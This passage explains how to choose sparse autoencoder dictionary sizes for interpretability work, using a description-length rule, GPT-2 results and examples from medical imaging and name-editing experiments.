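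The two studies used similar SAEs with the same number of active latents, but chose expansion factors that differ 16-fold. At an expansion factor of 16, about 80% of the latents for "monster" were dead. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, because gradients for one word probably vary less than activations from many brain scans, and the researchers had different aims. An expansion factor from one study is therefore little help in choosing a dictionary size for another.

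Description length offers a way to weigh size against error without judging interpretability by eye. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each activation, you send the index and activity of every active latent, then a correction for the remaining error. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every index, so it costs about L0 bits per activation. If the error is spread evenly over the n entries, like random noise, cutting it from E to E′ shortens the correction by (n/2)·log₂(E/E′) bits. Doubling the size is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than the fraction

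1 − 2^(−2·L0/n).

For Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, n is 768 and L0 is about 44, so a doubling must reduce the error by about 7.6% to be worthwhile. The error fell by about 9% or more with each doubling up to 49,152 latents, but by only 6% with the next doubling. By this rule, 49,152 is the best of their eight sizes.

That number balances two competing quantities and doesn't estimate how many features GPT-2 has. If L0 were 22, the required fall would be only about 3.9%, and a different size might be best. Real errors probably aren't spread evenly, which would change the length of the correction. Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length, but to decide which pieces of the weights belong together.

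The most direct way to choose a dictionary size is to try several on the task itself and judge them on examples that weren't used to make the choice. Leask and colleagues recommend this, and the SAEBench results show why better reconstruction can't replace it. Ahmed and colleagues corrected segmentation errors by changing latents, which raised the overlap with the true outline from 39.4% to 74.2% for the worst-affected kind of tissue. But they didn't compare dictionary sizes on this correction, so a dictionary half as large might have done equally well.

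Some results can also change with dictionary size. Ahmed and colleagues report that networks trained on adult and on childhood tumors share 58.9% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs falls as dictionaries grow, so this percentage would probably change with the expansion factor. Comparisons between pairs of patient groups are safer, since the expansion factor was the same for every pair.

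Makelov and colleagues' experiments suggest a more exact measure for tasks in which a researcher wants to change a model's behavior. She can count how many latents she has to edit to, for example, make the model treat "Anna" as "Maria" without changing anything else. For SAEs trained on sentences from the task, a few edits often worked about as well as editing with directions computed from labels. SAEs trained on general web text needed many more edits, and sometimes even 32 failed. If a larger dictionary splits the name over more latents, the number of edits will rise even as the reconstruction improves. The measure needs labels, and the best dictionary size for editing names may not be the best for other edits.
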